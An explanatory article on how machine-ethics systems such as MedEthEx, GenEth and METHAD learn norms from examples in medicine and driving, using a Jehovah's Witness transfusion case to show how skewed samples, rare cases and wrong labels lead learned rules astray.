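# Learning ethical behaviour from examples in high-stakes domains: skewed samples, scarce cases and the limits of imitation

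## How a system learns ethical behaviour from examples

Learning ethical behaviour from examples is an approach within machine ethics, the field that studies how machines can act acceptably towards people. The builders of such a system collect situations and the decisions that people took or approved in them, instead of programming norms, the standards of what the system may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. A learning procedure then turns these examples into a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that also covers situations nobody recorded. Medicine supplies many of the test cases. It is also where the approach faces the most difficulty, because examples are few and mistakes are grave.

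### A refusal of blood

On 7 June 2018 an ambulance took Rosa Edelmira Pindo Mulla from the Spanish town of Soria to La Paz hospital in Madrid. She had been bleeding from a uterine fibroid, and her haemoglobin had dropped from 12.2 to 4.7 g/dL in two days. She was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusion. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), she had registered an advance directive ten months earlier and signed a further refusal at the Soria hospital the night before. At 12.36 three anaesthetists at La Paz faxed the duty judge in Madrid to ask how to proceed with a patient who had "verbally expressed her rejection of all types of treatment". An hour later the judge, who had received neither document and did not know the patient's name, authorised whatever measures would save her life. Surgeons operated that afternoon and gave her three transfusions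 of red cells. She had arrived fully alert, and she learned of the order the next day.

Suppose an advisory system trained on records of earlier emergencies answers the fax instead of the judge. Each training example describes a situation, the options available at the time and the decision taken, and some also give reasons. The decision is the label, the answer the system is trained to reproduce. The system receives only a description of the situation, and in this case two descriptions were circulating.

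| | The fax to the judge | The medical and legal records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical state | Active bleeding, haemoglobin 4 g/dL | Haemoglobin 4.7 g/dL, little or no bleeding since the morning |
| What she refused | All types of treatment | Blood transfusion only |
| Form of the refusal | Spoken | Spoken, signed in hospital, and registered as a directive |
| Ability to decide | No information | Conscious, orientated, cooperative |

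Designers of clinical advisory systems try to capture information missing from the examples. One such system is METHAD, which Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) present in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, its coded parameters include decision-making capacity and any applicable advance directive. These parameters help only if someone enters the information.

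The reasons for a decision also matter. The judge reasoned that the State must protect life and that there was no reliable evidence that the patient had refused treatment. A learner given these reasons can connect the decision to the missing evidence, rather than learning only that a bleeding Jehovah's Witness was given blood.

### Writing norms down and learning them from cases

The adviser's builders could skip the examples and write the norm themselves. In this approach, people state what they already know about right conduct, and programmers translate it into a mechanism whose behaviour they can predict. Allen, Smit and Wallach called this the top-down approach, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) used their classification scheme to sort 48 systems.

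Medical ethics usually starts from the four principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* defines respect for autonomy as taking the patient's own preferences into account, beneficence as balancing benefits against risks, non-maleficence as preventing harm, and justice as distributing resources fairly. The principles are unranked, and each gives a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case at hand. When a patient refuses a transfusion, beneficence favours giving the blood and autonomy favours withholding it. Every paper on refused transfusions in the systematic review *Ethics in the operating room* describes the problem as a conflict between these two principles.

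Courts write more exact norms. The European Court of Human Rights held that, in an emergency, doctors must be able to establish that a person with legal capacity refused freely and understood what the refusal implied. The refusal must also be clear, specific and current. If doctors have reasonable grounds for doubt, they must make reasonable efforts to resolve it, and if they cannot, the duty to protect life prevails. This is almost precise enough to program, except for the word "reasonable". The Court accepted that what counts as a reasonable effort depends on the circumstances, but did not list them. Programmers who try to list them run into a problem that Tolmeijer and colleagues describe: a rule that a machine must follow strictly needs an amendment for every exception, and ends up extremely long.

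The bottom-up approach learns from judgements about cases, so it doesn't need explicit definitions. An experienced clinician who could not define a reasonable effort can often recognise one, and a system can learn from such judgements. The labels must be consistent, though, and even then the system may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its examples. Its results are also harder to verify. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) observes that explicit rules, whether written or learned, can draw on a long tradition of program verification, while formal proof for purely data-driven systems may be beyond current methods, leaving testing as the alternative. Hybrid systems use some written rules and learn the rest. In practice, nearly every learned system is partly hybrid, because somebody chose which facts to record and which options to offer, and those choices reflect a view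 of what matters.

### Four kinds of learner

Rule induction derives an explicit norm from examples. Its main method, inductive logic programming, takes positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Two American cases from Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) can serve as a small data set. Bernice Brooks, a competent adult, received blood against her will, and the Illinois Supreme Court later reversed the authorisation. Angelica Niebla was a child whose parents objected to transfusion, and a federal court upheld the dismissal of the family's claims against the county that had overridden the parents. If Brooks is a positive example of "honour the refusal" and Niebla a negative one, the rule "honour every religious refusal" covers too much. "Honour it if the patient is an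 adult" and "honour it if the patient refuses for herself" both fit, and the two cases give no basis for choosing between them. Background knowledge can provide one, which is why Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend the method where examples are scarce. They also value it for producing rules that people can read and correct. MedEthEx, an adviser for biomedical dilemmas, learned in this way when one action takes precedence over another, and GenEth extended the technique to several other domains.

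Supervised imitation reproduces decisions without forming a rule that anyone can read. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a statistical model takes the coded situation as input and returns a probability for each option. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the recorded options receive high probabilities. Such a model can be trained on contradictory records, which would leave a strict rule learner with no solution. However, it learns correlations, and Dyoub and colleagues stress that a correlation gives no reason why the same outcome should occur again. If nearly all the recorded refusals came from Jehovah's Witnesses, the model may rely on a patient's religion when it should rely on whether she actually refused.

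Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people were aiming at from a record of their behaviour, the information they had, and a model of how actions change the world. The result is a goal that the behaviour would serve, or a constraint that it never breaks. The system then plans its own actions towards that goal, so it can cope with situations that nobody demonstrated. The inference is often ambiguous. For example, if a hospital transfuses almost every severely anaemic patient but lets a few die, its doctors may value survival but refuse to override competent patients' wishes, or they may care less about those few. A separate, older objection is that what people do never establishes what they ought to do.

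Fine-tuning is also imitation, but it starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Trainers give the model prompts with replies they approve of and adjust it to make those replies more probable. The model has probably already been trained on court judgments, ethics textbooks and online arguments about blood transfusion, so a small set of examples can change its behaviour far outside the situations they describe, sometimes in ways the trainers did not want. The examples can also include reasons in ordinary prose, which a coded form has little room for.

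### Sample loss and expected loss

These methods differ in what they build, but each looks for something that fits its examples. Write the examples as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, for $i = 1, \dots, n$, where $x_i$ is a situation and $y_i$ its label. Let $\pi$ be a policy, and let the loss $\ell$ be the penalty for its answer, say 0 if the answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. The learner minimises the average loss on its sample:

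$$\hat{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\pi(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

What matters to patients is the expected loss over the cases that the system will meet, scored against the right answers:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ell\big(\pi(x),\, y^{*}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the mix of cases in actual use, and $y^{*}(x)$ is the right answer in situation $x$. The learner never observes $L$, which differs from $\hat{L}$ for three reasons: too few cases, the wrong mix of cases, and labels that are not the right answers.

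Suppose a hospital has 200 records of severe bleeding, and four of the patients competently refused blood. Two of those four records are wrongly labelled "transfuse" because the person deciding never learned of the refusal. The other two are correctly labelled "do not transfuse", and the remaining 196 are correctly labelled "transfuse". The crudest policy, transfusing everybody, disagrees with two of the 200 labels, so its sample loss is 1%.

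That figure is low partly by chance. If 3% of such patients at this hospital refuse in the long run, 200 records would contain about six refusals on average. With unlimited records from the same hospital, and half the refusals still mislabelled, the loss would be 1.5%, so more data closes this gap. The gap is larger for real learners, because they choose among many policies and tend to settle on one that happens to suit the records they have.

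Next the hospital lends its system to a referral centre known for operating without transfusion, as La Paz was, where 10% of patients refuse. If the rate of mislabelling stays the same, the loss is 5%. More records from the first hospital would not correct this difference, which is sample skew. The mix of patients can also change over time in one place. On 18 September 2026 the governing body of the Jehovah's Witnesses announced, in *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, that accepting red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets is now a matter of personal conscience, though whole blood remains forbidden. A policy that learned to withhold red cells from Witnesses is now unsafe, while one that learned to honour a current, competent refusal needs no change. After an earlier relaxation in March, concerning a patient's own stored blood, *Reconsidering blood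 refusal* (Glover, Adkins and colleagues, 2026) advised clinicians to confirm present wishes directly and not to infer them from past refusals. A learner will make that inference unless someone records the present wish among its inputs.

The last step is to score the policy against the right answers. It is wrong about every competent refusal, so its expected loss at the referral centre is 10%, ten times what the sample showed. Collecting more records with the same faulty labels would only repeat the error.

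Labels in real archives can stay wrong for years. The duty judge in Madrid upheld her own order, a provincial court dismissed the appeal, and in October 2019 the Constitutional Court declared a further appeal inadmissible. Anyone compiling a database of approved decisions in 2020 could have included this one in good faith. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found fault with the decision-making process, above all with what the judge had not been told, but declined to question the doctors' clinical assessment. Its judgment therefore does not simply reverse the label. Given only the fax, the right answer may have been to ask for the patient's file. A database that recorded only whether transfusions were given or withheld would not include that option.

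Choosing $\ell$ is also a moral decision. The 0-or-1 loss counts an avoidable death and a forced transfusion as equal errors, and any other weighting requires someone to decide how much worse one is than the other. Pindo Mulla described her transfusions as "like a rape of my person", but a loss function that measured only survival would count her treatment as a complete success.

### What makes a domain high-stakes for a learner

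In many applications the three gaps are tolerable because engineers can retrain the system after somebody notices a mistake. High-stakes domains are those where this remedy fails, often because retraining can't undo the harm. A later patient's good outcome can offset a bad one in an average, but it doesn't help a patient who has died or whose refusal doctors have overridden.

The cases that distinguish a good policy from a bad one may also be rare. In the invented hospital, "transfuse everybody" and "transfuse unless the patient competently refuses" lead to the same decision in 196 of the 200 records. They differ only in the other four, two of which are mislabelled.

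Feedback may arrive late or not at all. More than six years passed between the transfusions in Madrid and the judgment in Strasbourg, and the correction came only because the patient asked for a copy of the order and kept appealing. If she had let the matter drop, the court file would have shown a lawful authorisation, and the hospital's records would have shown that she survived.

The people affected also often cannot opt out, as a shopper can by ignoring a bad recommendation. Pindo Mulla was in an ambulance, unaware that anyone was asking a judge about her. The European Court of Human Rights observed in its notice of the ruling, *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), that nobody could supply the information the judge lacked, because neither Pindo Mulla nor anyone connected with her knew of the order.

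## How many cases a norm needs

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained MedEthEx on four refusals of medical treatment. The norm it learned gave an answer for all 18 cases they considered possible. This is the best-known evidence that a system can learn a norm from very few examples. How far the result applies in other settings depends on how the designers chose and scored the four cases and what kind of rule the program could produce.

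### Four refusals of treatment

MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended. The professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx cannot recommend forcing the treatment on the patient, so it could not have recommended the transfusions in Madrid.

Three prima facie duties apply: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous refusal rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

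In the antibiotic case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse a drug that would almost certainly save his life. The doctor should accept his decision. Another patient refuses a medicine because of false rumours about it. The doctor should accept this too, because the medicine would only ease the symptoms of a virus and so little is at stake. A man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he has no cancer, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The last patient refuses safe surgery for a large growth on his face, and the doctor thinks depression is the reason. In both of these cases the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues took the answers from two bioethicists' published work and from their own ethicist, and used only cases on which they believed ethicists agree.

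The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one:

| Training case | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Virus medicine | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions reverses every sign, which turns the four positive examples into four negative ones. Inductive logic programming then looks for a rule that fits all eight. Write $\Delta N$, $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$ for the differences in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy between one action and another. MedEthEx learned that the one action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

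$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Delta A \ge 3\\
&\Delta N \ge -1,\ \ \Delta B \ge -3,\ \ \Delta A \ge -1\\
&\Delta N \ge 1,\ \ \Delta A \ge -2\\
&\Delta B \ge 3,\ \ \Delta A \ge -2
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, a health professional should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or forfeit a large benefit. Otherwise the professional should accept it.

A simpler learner might give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores, but no weights fit these cases. In the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy must outweigh 4 points of non-maleficence plus 4 of beneficence. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points of each of those duties must outweigh 2 points of autonomy, so 4 points of each must outweigh 4 of autonomy. Together, the cases require 3 points of autonomy to outweigh 4, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. *Towards Ethical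 Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum, but the published rule contains no weights.

### What the four cases settle

The 18 possible cases combine three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy. The rule accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. For the other nine, it gives these answers:

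| If the professional accepts the refusal | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidable harm | Accept | Accept (virus medicine) | Try again (facial surgery) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (chemotherapy) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Four cases can settle so many others because each clause of the rule sets only minimum scores, so improving an action's score on some duty can never make that action less preferable. If the professional should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, it follows that the professional should also accept one when less is at stake.

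The contribution of this assumption can be calculated from the published scores. Of the $2^{18}$, or 262,144, ways to assign one of two answers to each of 18 cases, only 155 are compatible with rules of this form. The four training cases narrow the 155 to three. These three agree on 16 of the 18 cases and differ on the two in which accepting a less than fully autonomous refusal would cause harm but lose no benefit. MedEthEx answers "try again" in both. Anderson and colleagues count that as correct, but it comes from what they call the implementation's bias towards constraining as few duties as possible, not from the training cases.

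With so few examples, each label also matters a great deal. Seven of the 18 answers depend on the antibiotic case alone. These are the answers for every fully autonomous refusal that risks harm or gives up a large benefit. If someone had recorded "try again" for that patient, the label would not have contradicted the other three cases, so the program would not have rejected it.

### How GenEth builds a rule

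The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a successor that starts with neither. An ethicist enters cases one at a time and names the morally relevant features of each. GenEth infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature, and the ethicist confirms it. After every new case the program rebuilds its rule:

1. It subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one to make a positive example, and swaps the actions to make a negative one.
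2. It starts from a clause with every lower bound at its minimum, which covers all the examples, positive and negative.
3. It raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative example.
4. If this leaves a positive example uncovered, it adds another clause with minimum bounds and raises those in the same way, until the clauses together cover every positive example.

The published demonstration asks when a car's automated control should take over from the driver. Each number below is the advantage of the better action on one duty:

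| Case | What the driver is doing | Better action | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Drifting in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Speeding to hospital with a passenger | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
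| 4 | Braking for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | Take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | Greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6 | Not yet braking for a person ahead | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

After case 1, the rule's only condition is that the difference in autonomy must be at least −1. This is just strict enough to exclude the negative example, which scores −2. The rule would leave the drifting driver of case 2 in control, so GenEth also requires a difference of at least −1 in staying in lane. The clause still doesn't cover the right answer to case 2, because taking over lowers autonomy by 2 points. GenEth therefore adds a second clause that prefers any action with an advantage of at least 1 on staying in lane. Case 3 already fits the rule, so the rule doesn't change.

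In case 4, sudden braking will bring the vehicle behind into the driver's car. The ethicist widens the harm scale to record how serious this is, and the differences can now run from −4 to +4. GenEth sets a minimum for harm prevention and adds a clause on collisions. The rule now prefers one action to another if at least one of these lines is true:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge 1\\
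&\Delta_{\text{collision}} \ge 1\\
&\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -3
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ is the difference in how well the actions prevent harm. The rule gives the right answer in all four cases.

### A person in the road

This rule was learned without case 6, in which there is a person ahead, the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake, and time is running out. Compared with taking over, leaving the driver in control scores 0 on staying in lane, +2 on autonomy and −2 on preventing harm. These scores meet the minimums of −1, −1 and −3 in the clause with three conditions, so the rule favours leaving the driver in control. No clause supports taking over. Anderson and Anderson do not report this result, which is calculated here from the published rule.

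The error comes from the minimum of −3 for harm prevention. GenEth looks for the most general rule that fits its cases, so it raised this bound from −4 only far enough to exclude the wrong answer to case 4. A difference of −2 still passes. The same clause leaves the speeding driver of case 5 in control.

Once the ethicist enters cases 5 and 6, GenEth produces a rule with five clauses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
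&\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge 1\\
&\Delta_{\text{collision}} \ge 1\\
&\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 1\\
&\Delta_{\text{speed}} \ge 1,\ \ \Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1\\
&\Delta_{\text{lane}},\ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}},\ \Delta_{\text{speed}},\ \Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1
\end{aligned}
$$

The rule now takes control from both drivers, but still not from the driver on the way to hospital. One example of each kind was enough to repair it. The fault was also easy to find, because anyone can read the bounds and trace each clause to the cases behind it.

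The longer rule also has gaps. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automated control would hold the lane and hit the child. Under one clause, taking over is preferable because it does better at staying in lane, but under another, leaving the driver in control is preferable because it does better at preventing harm. When the rule makes each action preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally preferable. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule does not cover everything an assisted-driving system would have to do, and they call its answers to untested cases provisional.

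Rules that other systems learn from their first few examples can be just as wrong. Dyoub and colleagues trained a customer-service chatbot on short exchanges that a trainer had marked as ethical or unethical. The first example was an unsupported claim that a product was a healthy way to lose weight, and the program inferred from it that every answer to a customer is unethical. Given an example of an acceptable answer, the program then narrowed the rule to claims without supporting evidence.

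### When two cases contradict each other

New cases can also show that the scoring leaves something out. In *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a medication reminder system that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient won't take a medicine on time.

The ethicist began with a patient whom a missed dose would harm, for whom the system should notify. In the second case, the medicine offered only a small benefit and the patient didn't want it, so the system should not notify. No duty entered so far could justify that answer. GenEth prompted the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist added respect for autonomy. In the third case, the patient would benefit considerably, and the system should notify. This case had the same scores as the second on the existing scale but the opposite answer. The ethicist resolved the contradiction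 by widening the scale for benefit.

At this point GenEth had learned a rule that, according to Anderson and Anderson, gave the same answers to this dilemma as MedEthEx's rule. They then added a case in which the patient stood to benefit only slightly and did not respond to the reminder. This contradicted the case of the patient who had declined, and the ethicist added a duty to maximise interaction.

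GenEth can detect that two cases have identical descriptions but different answers, but a person has to work out what the descriptions leave out. The system can detect the conflict only if someone enters both cases. If nobody had thought of a silent patient, it would have treated silence as a refusal.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by comparing them with the judgement of ethicists. They called this the Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

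One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

About 60% of the questions were also training cases. The system was bound to repeat the answers it had learned for these, so they could test only whether other ethicists accepted those answers. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence of how the rules handle new cases. The driving section consisted of the six training cases and two others: a driver slightly over the speed limit, and a driver braking for a hay bale with no vehicle behind.

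The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson respond that people are less likely to let a system act by itself in such a sensitive area. They found clearer agreement in the other three domains, which they consider better suited to autonomous systems. The result is less reassuring for medicine, since the method did worst on questions where a wrong answer can override a patient's wishes.

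### How many random cases would be enough

The designers of these systems chose their examples. A hospital that trains a system on its records has to take the cases that happened to arrive. Learning theory gives a bound on how many it needs. Let $H$ be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, and $|H|$ the number of rules in it. Suppose that the learner always returns a rule that fits every example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule will be wrong in no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future cases if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

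$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

UW-Madison's lecture slides *Learning Theory Part 1* prove this. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It fits all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from the mix of cases the system will meet, that the labels are right, and that $H$ contains a correct rule.

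The number of examples needed depends heavily on the form of the rule. Suppose that each case consists of 20 yes-or-no features, which allow $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the norm is a list of conditions that must all hold, each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are $3^{20}$ possible rules. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the bound is 532 examples. If the rule can instead assign either answer to each combination, the bound rises to about 14.5 million examples, about 14 times the number of combinations.

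Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that every learner fails on some task that another learner could master if it sees fewer examples than half the number of possible cases. On that task, it has at least a one in seven chance of being wrong in at least an eighth of cases. A learner needs prior knowledge to avoid such failures, and restricting the form of the rule is one way to supply it.

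Even so, four cases were enough for MedEthEx, while the bound requires 193 random examples for the 155 rules that its form allows, with the same targets. Such bounds are generally not tight, according to the lecture slides, but the larger reason for the gap is that Anderson and colleagues did not pick cases at random. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns study learning from examples chosen by a helpful teacher. They define the teaching dimension as the smallest number of such examples that is sure to identify any rule in a given set. For a norm with $r$ required conditions among $n$ features, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives this number as $\min(r+2,\ n+1)$. A teacher can therefore convey a norm with two conditions among 20 features in four examples, whereas the bound requires 532 random ones.

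MedEthEx's training cases came close to this ideal. If the chemotherapy patient had stood to suffer some harm but lose no benefit, the four cases would have determined all 18 answers, and no smaller set could do so. But a teacher can choose cases this well only if they already know roughly where the norm changes from one answer to the other. Choosing cases this way may suit a hospital that wants to turn its ethicists' judgement into an explicit rule, but it doesn't help a hospital that hopes to discover the norm in its archive.

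### The chance of missing a kind of case

An archive may contain no example at all of the case that matters. If a kind of case makes up a fraction $p$ of the total, a random sample of $n$ cases misses it entirely with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one kind of case makes up 1% of all cases, a sample of 69 has about an even chance of missing it. The invented hospital's 200 records would have a 13% chance of missing it, and the hospital would need 299 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. The same formula limits what a series of tests with no violations can establish.

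A guarantee on the average error doesn't rule out this failure. At the invented hospital, where 3% of patients competently refuse blood, a system that transfuses everybody still meets a 5% error target. Lowering the target to 1% would exclude that policy, but learning a list of conditions over 20 features would then require 2,658 examples instead of 532. Every label would also have to be correct, and some in that hospital's records were not.

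### What the scores already decide

The small training sets work because people have made many of the moral decisions beforehand. With MedEthEx, the professional judges whether a refusal is fully autonomous and enters +2 or +1, so the system never learns to make that judgement. In Madrid this was the difficult part, and if someone had entered the wrong score, the rule would still have used it.

The choice of scale also affects the learned rule. In the medication reminder, autonomy had only one positive level, so the ethicist could not distinguish a fully autonomous refusal from a doubtful one. The resulting rule notifies the overseer whenever a missed dose would cause harm. MedEthEx would have accepted a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient would die as a result.

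Even the definition of a feature can change the rule's answer. In case 6 the car is about to hit somebody, but both actions score 0 on avoiding a collision because Anderson and Anderson use "collision" for damage to vehicles. If the ethicist had given taking over the better score on this feature, the four-case rule would have rated the two actions equally preferable instead of favouring the driver.

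Designers can record more features of each situation, as METHAD's designers did, to leave fewer of these decisions to the person entering the scores. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so they must find more cases or make stronger assumptions about the form of the norm.

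## When common cases outweigh a rare exception

MedEthEx and GenEth learned from a few cases chosen to show where a norm starts to require a different answer. METHAD instead learned from 69 clinical cases that Meier and colleagues took from published collections, so the mix of cases depended largely on what those collections contained. In these cases, when a treatment offered a large benefit and little risk, the right answer was nearly always to give it. METHAD learned this pattern so strongly that it leaned towards treatment even when a competent patient had refused it.

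### How METHAD reaches a recommendation

METHAD advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention, in dilemmas that range from abortion to the withdrawal of treatment. The user fills in up to 20 inputs. Some describe how much the intervention could lengthen life or improve its quality, what harm it could do, and how likely each effect is. Others describe the patient, such as whether they prefer a better life to a longer one. The user rates the patient's decision-making capacity on a four-level scale from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, the user also enters how closely any advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

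These inputs feed a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which nodes influence one another through weighted connections. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts, such as whether the patient has reached the age of majority, and others represent beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. Write $a_i(t)$ for the value of node $i$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ for the weight of the connection from node $i$ to node $j$. At the next step, node $j$ takes the value

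$$a_j(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i(t)\Big)$$

where $f$ is an S-shaped function that keeps every value between 0 and 1, such as $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The map repeats this calculation until the values settle. The output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

A much smaller, invented map shows the effect of the weights. Suppose its output node receives beneficence at 0.9 with a weight of 3, non-maleficence at 0.8 with a weight of 1, and a refusal node that equals 1 when a competent patient has said no. If the refusal has a weight of −2, the total is 2.7 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.5, and the output is 0.82 in favour of treatment. With a weight of −5, the total is −1.5 and the output is 0.18. The refusal lowers the output in both cases, but it outweighs the case for treatment only in the second.

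In METHAD, the team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which nodes to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with a pool of random sets of weights. It tests each set on the training cases, selects those whose recommendations come closest to the labels, and combines them into a new generation, with occasional random changes. It stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve. As Meier and colleagues describe it, the procedure gives no kind of case priority. A set of weights that fits most cases closely but misses a few refusals can therefore beat one that gets the refusals right but fits everything else slightly worse.

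### Where the labels came from

Meier and colleagues rejected court judgments as a source of labels because judges take account of factors that are irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because respondents can't absorb the detail of a clinical case. They instead used cases of the kind that come before clinical ethics committees, taken from several published collections to reduce the influence of any one hospital or country. The collections often suggested a solution. When they didn't, the team's own ethicists predicted what a committee would most likely decide and used that as the label.

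METHAD leaves out justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. Theories of fair distribution conflict, and health systems follow different ones, so including justice would have required political and economic assumptions that Meier and colleagues wanted to avoid in a pilot study. METHAD evaluates only what is right for the individual patient, and the user must decide whether, for example, a treatment costs too much. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reject this division. They argue that social and economic circumstances are inseparable from the other factors in an ethical judgement, and that a system like METHAD would operate in a health service where access to critical care is already unequal.

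Justice can also affect the labels even when it is left out of the inputs. If a committee rejected a treatment partly because of its cost, METHAD would attribute the decision to something it does record, such as a small benefit. Meier and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as omitted-variable bias, with a different example. If users had no way to enter a loss in quality of life, METHAD would learn to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, however painful, as long as the patient consented.

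### Agreement with the ethicists

With only 69 cases, the team could not set many aside for testing. They used three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the cases and testing on the remaining third in each of three rounds. They shuffled the cases and stratified them by type so that the training and test sets contained the same mix. Because the genetic algorithm depends partly on chance, they trained ten models in each round and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the intervention.

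METHAD agreed with the labels on 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
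| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

The drop from 92% to 75% is unsurprising, since each round had only about 46 cases for setting 54 weights. The models did worst on the mental health cases. Each model had two of them to learn from, and the models agreed with the label on the third only 27% of the time.

Whether 75% is a good score also depends on how many labels favour treatment. If 70% of them did, a system that approved every intervention would score almost as well.

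### The refusals METHAD got wrong

The team had particular trouble with cases in which a fully competent patient refuses a treatment that would bring great medical benefit. Textbooks often use the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. METHAD's output for these cases was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 above the label, towards treating the patient against their will. Meier and colleagues note that most ethicists consider such a refusal binding even if the patient will die.

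The 92% agreement on refusals in the table seems to contradict this. The table probably describes METHAD after the team had corrected the fault, but an error of this size can also count as agreement. If the label is 0 and the output is 0.4, both fall below 0.5. The average distance between output and label is therefore a useful second measure. It was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

Meier and colleagues trace the fault to the training cases, many of which combined a likely and substantial gain in life expectancy, few side effects and a good quality of life with a strong recommendation to treat. Meier (2026) adds in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that patients usually want such treatments, so respect for autonomy also favoured treatment in the vast majority of cases. Beneficence and autonomy rarely conflicted, and there were too few refusals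 on religious grounds for METHAD to learn which principle should prevail.

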